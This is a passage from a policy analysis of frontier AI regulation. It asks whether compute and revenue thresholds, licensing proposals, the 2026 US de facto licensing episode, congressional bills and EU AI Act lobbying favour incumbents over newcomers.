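| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
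| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Providers above 10^25 operations, with no revenue test | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

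A company cannot escape the revenue test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates as well as its own. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A start-up in which Microsoft or Google holds a minority stake without control would still count as small.

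Developers that meet the compute test but not the revenue test have lighter duties. The law firm ZwillGen notes that all frontier developers in California must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. The report covers items such as the model's intended uses and supported languages, which a small company could describe at little cost. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than an earlier bill the governor had vetoed.

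Revenue is a good measure of whether a company can afford compliance, but it is a poor guide to what the company's models can do. Under the revenue test, a laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a very dangerous model and owe only the lighter duties because it had not yet sold anything.

The three state laws have similar requirements so far. If they differed more, complying with all three could add up to a large fixed cost. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that SB 315 largely follows the California and New York laws, apart from the audit. A developer can probably reuse much of its paperwork from one state to the next. Illinois also makes some provision for developers that comply with designated federal requirements, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*.

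The penalties are less well matched to size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer that has just reached $500 million and 0.005 per cent for one with $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of revenue would cost the larger company $600 million. A fixed maximum fine thus also favours large firms, because breaking the law costs them a smaller share of their revenue.

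### Compliance costs against training costs

Little evidence has been published on what these laws cost a developer, and most estimates concern much smaller AI products. Wu and Liu cite a study for the European Commission that put the yearly cost of complying with the AI Act at €29,277 for a product that costs €170,000 to develop, or about 17 per cent of the development cost. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system.

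Wu and Liu think the Commission's figure was too low. They ran PerceptIn, a start-up that made small self-driving vehicles, and report that compliance cost $344,000 for an average project, 2.3 times as much as research and development. This is one company's account of its own costs, and its vehicles carried people on public roads. Much of the expense also came from a lack of settled rules. In one European city, approval took 400 working days instead of the 20 the company had planned for, because each answer led to more questions. In China, which had no relevant rules yet, the company had to design its own tests and convince officials that they were good enough. Waiting to regulate would not have spared PerceptIn these costs, and clear early rules might have reduced them.

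Costs on this scale are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training with 10^26 operations at about $100 million. A €400,000 compliance bill would be less than 0.5 per cent of that, and the hypothetical $5 million duty would be 5 per cent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that training programmes for the most capable models cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and will cost $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. The $5 million duty would be 0.5 per cent of a $1 billion training cost.

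Training costs had already concentrated the market before any of these laws existed. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. Developing a model is very expensive, but serving another customer costs little, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among developers of less capable models. A duty that cost every developer $5 million to comply with could seriously harm that competition, but it would add little to the obstacles facing a company that wants to compete at the frontier.

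This comparison leaves out the cost of delay. If a developer had to hold back a finished model for three months, the lost sales could easily exceed the cost of the paperwork. The state laws mostly require developers to publish and report, and let them release models without prior approval. A system that required approval could cost far more than these estimates suggest, even if the paperwork were cheap.

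### The jump at the threshold

A developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million would owe the whole $5 million. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $25 million in sales to cover that cost. So a firm that expected revenue between $500 million and $525 million would make more money by staying just below the threshold.

Some firms stay small to avoid rules that apply above a certain size. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Using data from 1995 to 2007, they found unusually many firms with just under 50 employees and unusually few with just over. They estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Their main estimate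 of the loss to the economy was about 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

Productive French firms that stop at 49 employees never grow into challengers to larger ones. The same could happen in AI, but is less likely. France has many firms with around 50 employees, and most of them grow slowly. Few AI developers have revenue near $500 million and a model above the compute threshold, and those that do tend to grow fast. A company that doubles its revenue every year would go from $500 million to $525 million in less than a month. The French laws also add a cost for every worker, so the burden keeps growing with the firm, whereas the cost of a fixed reporting duty falls as a share of revenue as the developer grows.

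Illinois softens the jump in costs slightly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that a developer's audit duty begins in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Increasing the duty gradually with revenue would soften the jump further, though regulators cannot easily require only part of an audit. If the duty began at a tenth of its full cost at $500 million in revenue and reached full cost at $5 billion, firms at both ends would pay 0.1 per cent of revenue.

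Developers may also try to stay below the compute threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that capability may come to depend less on the scale of a model's initial training. A company could then build a highly capable model without being covered by the law. That would weaken the law as a safeguard but would hardly protect incumbents, since a newcomer could do the same.

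### Costs passed on to customers and smaller developers

Small developers that are exempt from a rule may still bear some of its costs. A covered company could raise its prices, although $5 million spread over billions of dollars in sales would barely change them. It could also require customers by contract to carry out tests, keep records or accept liability. A start-up that builds its product on the company's model may have little choice but to agree.

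Many small companies fine-tune existing models, which means training them further for a particular task. A badly written law could treat these companies as developers of frontier models. The European Commission's guidelines mostly avoid this by treating a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes a stricter limit of 15 per cent. For a model that cost $100 million to train, a company would still have to spend more than $15 million on fine-tuning to exceed that limit, which few small companies could afford.

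California's law is less clear, because it counts the compute used in both the original training and later fine-tuning. On one reading, a small company that slightly modified somebody else's frontier model would become a frontier developer. Its revenue would be too low for most of the duties to apply, but it might have to publish a transparency report.

Companies that publish open-weight models cannot monitor how people use them or recall them after release, because anyone can download and run a copy. A duty to monitor every user, or to be able to shut down every copy, would therefore make open release impossible, while a company like OpenAI could comply at some cost. This is a stronger version of raising rivals' costs, because open-weight developers could not comply however much they spent. The duty would also hurt small companies that use open models to avoid depending on the largest developers.

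The state laws mostly avoid this problem, since an open-weight developer can publish a safety framework and report incidents like anyone else. The EU exempts open models from some of its documentation requirements unless they carry systemic risk. How much the EU's rules cost an open-weight developer will depend on what regulators expect it to do about risks that appear after release.

### Thresholds that fall or fail to adjust

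A threshold can exempt small firms today and cover them later without anyone changing the law. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, $500 million in ten years would be worth about $370 million in today's money. Computation is also getting cheaper. If its price halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost $25 million in five years.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models currently exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. With a compute threshold alone, many small developers would eventually face the full set of duties. The revenue test prevents this because a company with $50 million in sales would face only the lighter duties, no matter how many operations it used.

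The EU has no such protection. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, training a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 costs about $10 million. A company with $50 million in revenue could afford that, and a $5 million compliance bill would take 10 per cent of its revenue. The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, but it would have to do so before many small companies crossed it.

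Legislators might also lower a threshold on purpose. Covered companies have a reason to support this once they have paid for their own safety teams, much as the large textile mills apparently supported the limits on cotton dust. They could argue, perhaps correctly, that small developers had become just as dangerous. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). This gives the legislature a regular occasion to raise a threshold that has become too low, but also gives lobbyists a regular occasion to push for a lower one.

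### Trust as an advantage

The websites that kept Google after the GDPR suggest another way covered firms could gain. A bank or hospital choosing an AI supplier may prefer one that has passed an independent audit, which Illinois will require of large developers from 2028. A start-up below the threshold is exempt, but it may lose the contract without an audit. If it buys one to compete, it still has to pay a fixed cost out of a small revenue.

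*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a market in which customers buy only from AI vendors that meet a visible standard, such as a certificate. Vendors in the model do only enough to meet the standard, and they reduce the harm their systems cause only as far as they expect regulators to find it and punish them. Customers who cannot easily change vendors also check their vendors less, because finding a problem does them little good.

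In a worked example from Burnat and Davidson, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. It is still 37 per cent when switching is difficult and there are no independent audits. Easier switching lowers it to 27 per cent, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the theory, and their model does not compare large vendors with small ones. The model shows that a vendor can win customers with a certificate that doesn't prove much about safety.

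But if a certificate required a demanding audit that made large developers safer, buyers would be right to prefer them, and the public would gain something from the business that start-ups lost. The harm to competition is greatest when the audit is expensive but reveals little.

### Entry and exit so far

There is almost no direct evidence yet on whether these laws have kept anyone out of the market. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. Vipra and Korinek had already found concentration at the frontier in 2023, before any of these laws applied, so that concentration is not evidence against the laws.

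Researchers could look for developers that hold their revenue or training compute just below a threshold, or for start-ups that abandon a large model and give compliance as the reason. They should keep looking for several years, because in the vendor study a market that changed sharply in one week had mostly changed back by the end of the year. Garicano and his colleagues could compare thousands of French firms on either side of a threshold, but only a handful of AI developers are above the American thresholds, so researchers will have to rely on individual cases for some time.

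## Approval before release

Developers covered by the American state laws on frontier AI can release a model without prior approval. Under a system of prior approval, also called licensing, a regulator would have to approve a model before its release, and in some versions before its training. Licensing carries a greater risk of entry-barrier capture than a duty to publish or report, even if the paperwork costs the same. A company that has published its report can start selling, but a license applicant has to wait for a decision and may be refused.

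### How approval can favour incumbents

Waiting for approval hurts a newcomer more than an incumbent. Suppose each has a new model ready and the review takes six months. The incumbent keeps selling its older, approved models. The newcomer has nothing else to sell and spends $40 million a month from the $300 million it has in the bank. When the review ends, the newcomer has $60 million left, and the incumbent may be close to finishing its next model. The incumbent also loses sales of its new model during the review, so it benefits from slow reviews only if they hold back enough competition to make up for that loss.

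The possibility of refusal also makes it harder for a newcomer to raise money. If a model costs $100 million to train and would be worth $150 million once released, investors can expect a profit of $50 million. If the regulator refuses one application in three, the model's expected value falls to $100 million and the expected profit disappears. A company with ten models in development faces the same odds on each, but a single refusal will not ruin it.

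Approval also gives officials more discretion. They can easily check whether a company has published a safety report, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe enough to release. An agency could therefore treat similar models differently, and nobody could easily prove favouritism. The Civil Aeronautics Board used its discretion over certificates to keep new airlines out of scheduled interstate service for decades. Politicians can use this discretion too. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration can extract concessions from a laboratory if it controls the laboratory's access to revenue.

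Finally, an agency that has to approve or reject a model must understand it right away, and the people who understand it best work for the applicant. The first companies to apply would teach officials what a good safety test looks like. Later applicants might then have to pass tests that suit the first companies' models, much as developers of unusual reactors had to seek exemptions from rules written for light-water plants.

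### The case for approval

In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid form of a drug for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

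*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, uses this history to argue for acting before a similar disaster with AI. A duty to disclose what the company knew would not have helped the patients, because the company did not know that its product was deadly. Requiring approval makes a company produce the missing evidence before it can sell its product. It also prevents some harm that no fine could undo. For example, a company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot take them back.

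The proposal adapts the process by which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. It has four stages:

1. A company that plans to use more than a certain amount of computation applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the timetable and the capabilities it expects at each point, and the regulator verifies its safety and security measures.
2. The regulator monitors the training. Meanwhile the two sides draw up a "certification basis", in which the regulator lists the requirements for release and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
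3. After training, the regulator checks the results of these experiments against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions for its release, along with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

*Certified Safe* points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That count leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, which shows that even an experienced regulator can depend too heavily on an applicant.

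Most small firms would escape the process, because few could afford to train a model above the compute threshold. Under the proposal, agencies and companies would also look for ways to reduce the regulatory burden before approval begins. The regulator would have to protect applicants' information, which matters to a newcomer whose only advantage over larger companies may be a technical idea.

The threshold works well for a start-up that builds products on other companies' models, but it doesn't help a challenger that has raised $100 million to train its own, which is the kind of newcomer incumbents have most reason to fear. *Certified Safe* lists the threshold among its unsolved problems because it may cover safe models. As more models cross the threshold, a regulator that can handle five applications a year may also be very slow to process fifty.

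The order of the stages both helps and hurts a challenger. If the regulator refused a model before training, the challenger would avoid the cost of training it. The regulator would also avoid the pressure that the Atomic Energy Commission created for itself in 1956, when it let a company build a reactor before deciding whether the reactor could run. But the challenger and the regulator settle the requirements for release only during training, so the challenger has to start spending before it knows exactly what they are.

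The effects of an approval rule also depend on what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad. If a company may release its product once the deadline passes, a slow agency cannot keep newcomers out, but it may let something dangerous through. If the company must wait for approval, the public is safer, but the delay hurts newcomers.

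### The improvised system of 2026

In 2026 the United States acquired something close to a licensing system without passing a law to create one. In June President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models, calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it does not create mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law journal, observed that the administration could not lawfully have done so without using an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

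The administration soon turned to export control law, which restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The Commerce Department invoked it against Anthropic on 12 June. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute in New York, described a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using the company's new model, Claude Fable 5. Lee (2026) explained in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that, as a result, Anthropic had to take its two most powerful models off the market altogether. They returned on 1 July.

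On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI added that such vetting should not become the norm in the long run.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the secrecy. The campaign group Protect Democracy, which had sued to see the policy, obtained 132 pages of records, but these revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has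 been partly revealed*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it.

This was the most discretionary kind of approval, but there is little sign that the industry had captured it. It first hurt a leading incumbent, which could not sell its best models for almost three weeks, and then that company's largest rival. On the evidence so far, the episode does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test, because politicians and their officials made the decisions and OpenAI openly disliked the process.

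Some observers suspected a political motive for the order against Anthropic. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, raised the suspicion that the order was connected to the company's long dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make it less likely that the administration was simply singling out Anthropic, but they do not rule out a political motive for the earlier order.

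Even so, a system like this can protect incumbents without anyone intending it. A newcomer cannot prepare for tests it is not allowed to read about, or even find out whether its model needs them, while OpenAI and Anthropic have staff in Washington who can ask. The system also gives every developer a reason to seek officials' goodwill, perhaps by dropping an objection to some military use or by supporting the administration in public. A company that succeeded could ask officials to review its rivals' models more slowly. This kind of political control could therefore turn into capture, although nothing published so far shows that it has.

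The events of 2026 are weak evidence against a licensing statute, because a statute could supply the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that were missing. They are better evidence against the assumption, often made by opponents of early legislation, that delay means no regulation. Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, but companies were still regulated by officials who did not have to explain their decisions. Axios' *AI+ Government* described these interventions in individual companies, made without clear rules, as a "shadow AI policy". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order had amounted to compulsory approval from the start.

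The leading companies have since tried to limit the government's power to block models, which would be surprising if they saw licensing mainly as a way to keep out competitors. Altman had proposed a licensing agency in 2023, but OpenAI did not want the 2026 process to last. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Yet Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the company's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The bill would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware. If Congress weakened the government's powers at the companies' request, that would be closer to corrosive capture than to an entry barrier. But the companies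 may simply have wanted to avoid a repeat of June.

### Three bills in Congress

Three federal proposals were current in early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan had published a revised FRONTIER Act in November. On 2 December, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* and found that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

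| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | The regulator must approve each model first | The company, but the Commerce Secretary can block it | The company, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
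| Who must comply | Developers of the most advanced models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones in the July version |
| What a newcomer would face | No sales until it has passed the tests and received approval | Tests before release and before its own staff use the model | A public report on each model, and outside verification once it is very large (July version) |

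MONITOR would create the highest barrier to entry. A newcomer could not earn anything from its first frontier model until the regulator approved it, so an understaffed agency could delay its revenue. Hashim and colleagues say that the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Newcomers would still be better off if it replaced a secret framework with a public procedure. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", but those companies may not want his version of it.

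The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards. Government employees would do the testing, so a developer could not choose a lenient tester. But the government would need enough evaluators to place some in every company, and a newcomer might have to wait for them while established developers already had theirs.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources they put into development. The form of the limit would matter a great deal to competition, because a limit on growth could preserve the leader's advantage without excluding anyone. Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 operations and a challenger with 10^25. If each doubles its computation every year, the most the limit allows, the leader will still be using ten times as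 much in 2030. If instead no company may exceed 2 × 10^26 operations, the challenger can catch up.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If Congress passed it early in 2027, companies would not have to meet most of its requirements until the second half of 2028. The Commerce Secretary, however, could almost immediately begin issuing emergency orders to halt models. The bill's most discretionary power would therefore take effect before most of the rules that might guide it. The sponsors intend this power only for a "serious and immediate danger" and promise due process, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

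A newcomer would have the easiest time under FRONTIER, because it would not need approval and the bill contains no binding federal safety standards. The version that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July divided developers by size. All would have to publish a report when they released a new frontier model, large ones would also have to report catastrophic risks, and only the very largest would need independent verification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A June draft had set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue, the same as in the state laws, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

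The penalties in the July version were less favorable to small companies. A developer could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. At the maximum rate, fines for one violation would equal a year's revenue after 50 days for a company with $50 million in revenue, but only after more than 13 years for one with $5 billion.

FRONTIER's greater weakness is that it might not protect the public very much. Without binding standards, how safe a model has to be is unclear. The July text defined an acceptable reduction of catastrophic risk as one that leaves a model's expected benefits greater than that risk, and companies and their verifiers could disagree widely about both. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked that the government, rather than AI companies, set the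 standards. The choice between MONITOR and FRONTIER is therefore partly a choice between the risk that an approval requirement keeps competitors out and the risk that a standard is so loose that the industry can decide what it means, both of which are forms of capture.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This makes it harder for companies to use a weak federal law to get rid of a strict state one, but it could also mean that developers need a second approval. In November California announced proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). If California went further and required its own approval, a developer that wanted to sell nationwide would have to wait for the slower of the two agencies.

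## Lobbying over general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

Researchers can compare what companies asked for in the EU's AI Act with what the EU enacted, which they cannot yet do in the US because Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. The Act's rules on general-purpose models changed several times between 2021 and 2024, and journalists and campaigners have used freedom of information requests to obtain papers that companies sent to officials in those years. Companies mostly tried to avoid or lighten duties on their models, and they partly succeeded. None of the company requests reported so far was for a rule that would plainly have kept competitors out.

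### Who should bear the duties

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act regulated uses of AI instead of the underlying technology. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. It contained no duties for general-purpose models. A start-up that built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's GPT-3 would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but OpenAI would not.

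In 2022 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, discussed whether developers should share this burden. Google and Microsoft argued that it belonged with the companies that use a model for risky purposes. They had a point, because the same model can suggest recipes or rank job applicants, and only the company using it knows which it will do. But that company usually cannot inspect the training data or change the model. It is also wasteful for every customer to run the same tests. If 1,000 firms build recruitment tools on one model and each spends €20,000 testing it for bias, they spend €20 million in total, when the developer might have run most of the tests once for €500,000.

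OpenAI's lobbying is the best documented, because Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published the company's lobbying paper in TIME and described official records of its meetings. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September the company sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page paper asking legislators to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its output could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". OpenAI also asked to be allowed to update its systems for safety reasons without a new official assessment, and to have uses such as drafting job descriptions excluded from the high-risk category.

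The Council settled its position in late 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the position would apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but leave the Commission to work out the difficult details later. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so the documents it has obtained are better evidence than the conclusions it draws from them.

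### Parliament's text of June 2023

In March 2023 the two members leading Parliament's work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they could write complex texts without human oversight. Members of Parliament recorded 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, the most in any month that year. Companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of the 277 meetings recorded by mid-October, or two-thirds, up from 56 per cent between 2019 and 2022.

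Parliament abandoned the proposal and instead adopted a new Article 28b in June, with separate duties for "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Developers would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used for training.

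This text met several of OpenAI's requests. It dropped the amendment OpenAI opposed and added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. But Parliament may have had its own reasons for the changes. Axel Voss, a conservative member, had correctly objected that the March proposal would label many harmless activities high-risk. Article 28b also gave OpenAI duties that were not in the 2021 proposal. Altman said in May that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI told Perrigo that officials had asked for its paper and that it supported a separate category for foundation models.

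### What companies asked for in the final negotiations

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text. By autumn 2023, senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Google and Microsoft sent position papers to member governments. Meta sent a 134-page table that set its wording beside the three institutions' drafts, in the format the negotiators used.

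In October the Spanish government, which chaired the Council, proposed tiered duties. According to Hub France IA (2024), a French AI association, and its partners, all foundation models would have transparency duties, and "very capable" ones, defined by the computation used to train them, would have more. Widely used general-purpose systems would have a further set of duties.

The table compares some of the companies' requests from September and October 2023 with the law that legislators eventually adopted.

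| Request | Company | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Every developer must publish a summary of its training content |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Developers of the most capable models must test them, but the Act does not require outside experts |
| Cover only the most capable models | Microsoft | Those models have the heaviest duties, but others have some too |
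| Drop the special tier for advanced models | Google | The tier remains, with a compute threshold |
| Limit transparency rules to images, audio and video, or to deep fakes | Microsoft, Google | The rules cover chatbots and generated text as well |
| Report energy efficiency instead of environmental impact | Microsoft | Developers must document energy consumption |

Legislators rejected several of the requests, including the one that all three companies made. Where the law does match a company's request, others had sometimes asked for the same thing. For example, the American government had also suggested that outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

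Microsoft and Google disagreed about the tiers. Microsoft wanted duties for only the most capable models, which would have spared small developers as well as some of Microsoft's own products. A company trying to use regulation to keep out competitors would have wanted the duties to cover small developers. Google (2023) objected that thresholds based on size, users, computation or data would fail to identify risk. Without thresholds, any remaining duties would have applied to small developers too, but Google was trying to remove the extra duties.

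Microsoft sent its request on 13 October, four days before the press reported the new tiers. The Observatory infers that the company had inside information. This inference is plausible, although Microsoft could have made the same argument without inside information.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the fear of American dominance

Two small European developers had more effect on the negotiations than their size would suggest. Mistral, a French start-up founded in spring 2023, had about 20 employees. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an ally of President Macron, led its lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company was founded, and that Macron invited the company to dinner. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another start-up at that dinner, wrote that the French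 state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before.

Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In its lobbying papers, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications of AI, not models. The German government adopted the same position.

These companies and their allies argued that American firms already dominated AI and that strict duties would stop Europe from catching up. O wrote that Parliament's text "de facto prohibits the emergence of European" language models. He also helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs". As a minister in 2022, he had called for more regulation, even if Europe's rules then differed from America's. He changed his position after he joined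 an AI company, but Parliament had also added new duties for models in the meantime. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models* made a similar case for independent developers, who could not afford the compliance departments that large companies have.

Here the claim that early rules create moats came from the firms those moats would exclude. If they were right, the obvious remedy was to exempt small developers. But on 18 November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, which would have lightened the rules for everyone. The paper said that Europe needed rules that encouraged innovation and competition. It proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reports.

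Companies could choose whether to sign a code, which would bind those that did, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. There would be no penalties at first. Developers would publish technical information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias tests, according to Agence Europe. Parliament's negotiators had suggested binding only the largest developers, most of them American. The three governments replied that customers might then trust the exempt European companies less. This was a reasonable worry, but their proposal would also have freed American companies such as OpenAI and Google from any binding duties on their models.

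European industry was divided over whether the Act should cover foundation models. The Centre for Future Generations said that more than 45,000 small and medium-sized digital companies supported including them. Many such companies build products on other firms' models, so they would have gained if the developers had to do more of the safety work. On the other side was DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include large American technology companies. *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), which it published, noted that barely 3 per cent of the world's AI "unicorns", start-ups worth more than $1 billion, came from the EU.

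In February 2024, two months after the negotiations ended, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would distribute Mistral's models. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the Act had noticed Microsoft and Google lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. Nothing published so far shows that the two companies had agreed that Mistral would lobby for Microsoft. Both would have benefited from a law without duties on models, so they may have wanted the same thing without any agreement.

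### The compromise of December 2023

The paper put the whole Act at risk, since Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting over the same demand. The Commission responded with a text that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The negotiators reached a deal in December after a 36-hour meeting.

Under the deal, every developer of a general-purpose model must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Only developers of models above the compute threshold must also assess and reduce systemic risks. According to the Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold at the time. Article 28b would have required every developer of a foundation model to deal with foreseeable risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

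Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable for us". Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said it was "fine" after improvements "on the finish line". But the three governments did not get what their paper asked for, because the duties are binding and the Commission can fine companies that break them. Codes remain only as one way for a developer to show that it complies. The law also placed its heaviest duties on OpenAI, then the market leader, and not on its European challengers.

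### The Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

The Act's duties for model developers are stated in general terms, so their practical effect depends on a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office wrote the Code. The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the final version in July 2025, and about 1,000 people and organisations could comment on the drafts. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, concluded that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages from early on", as Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports.

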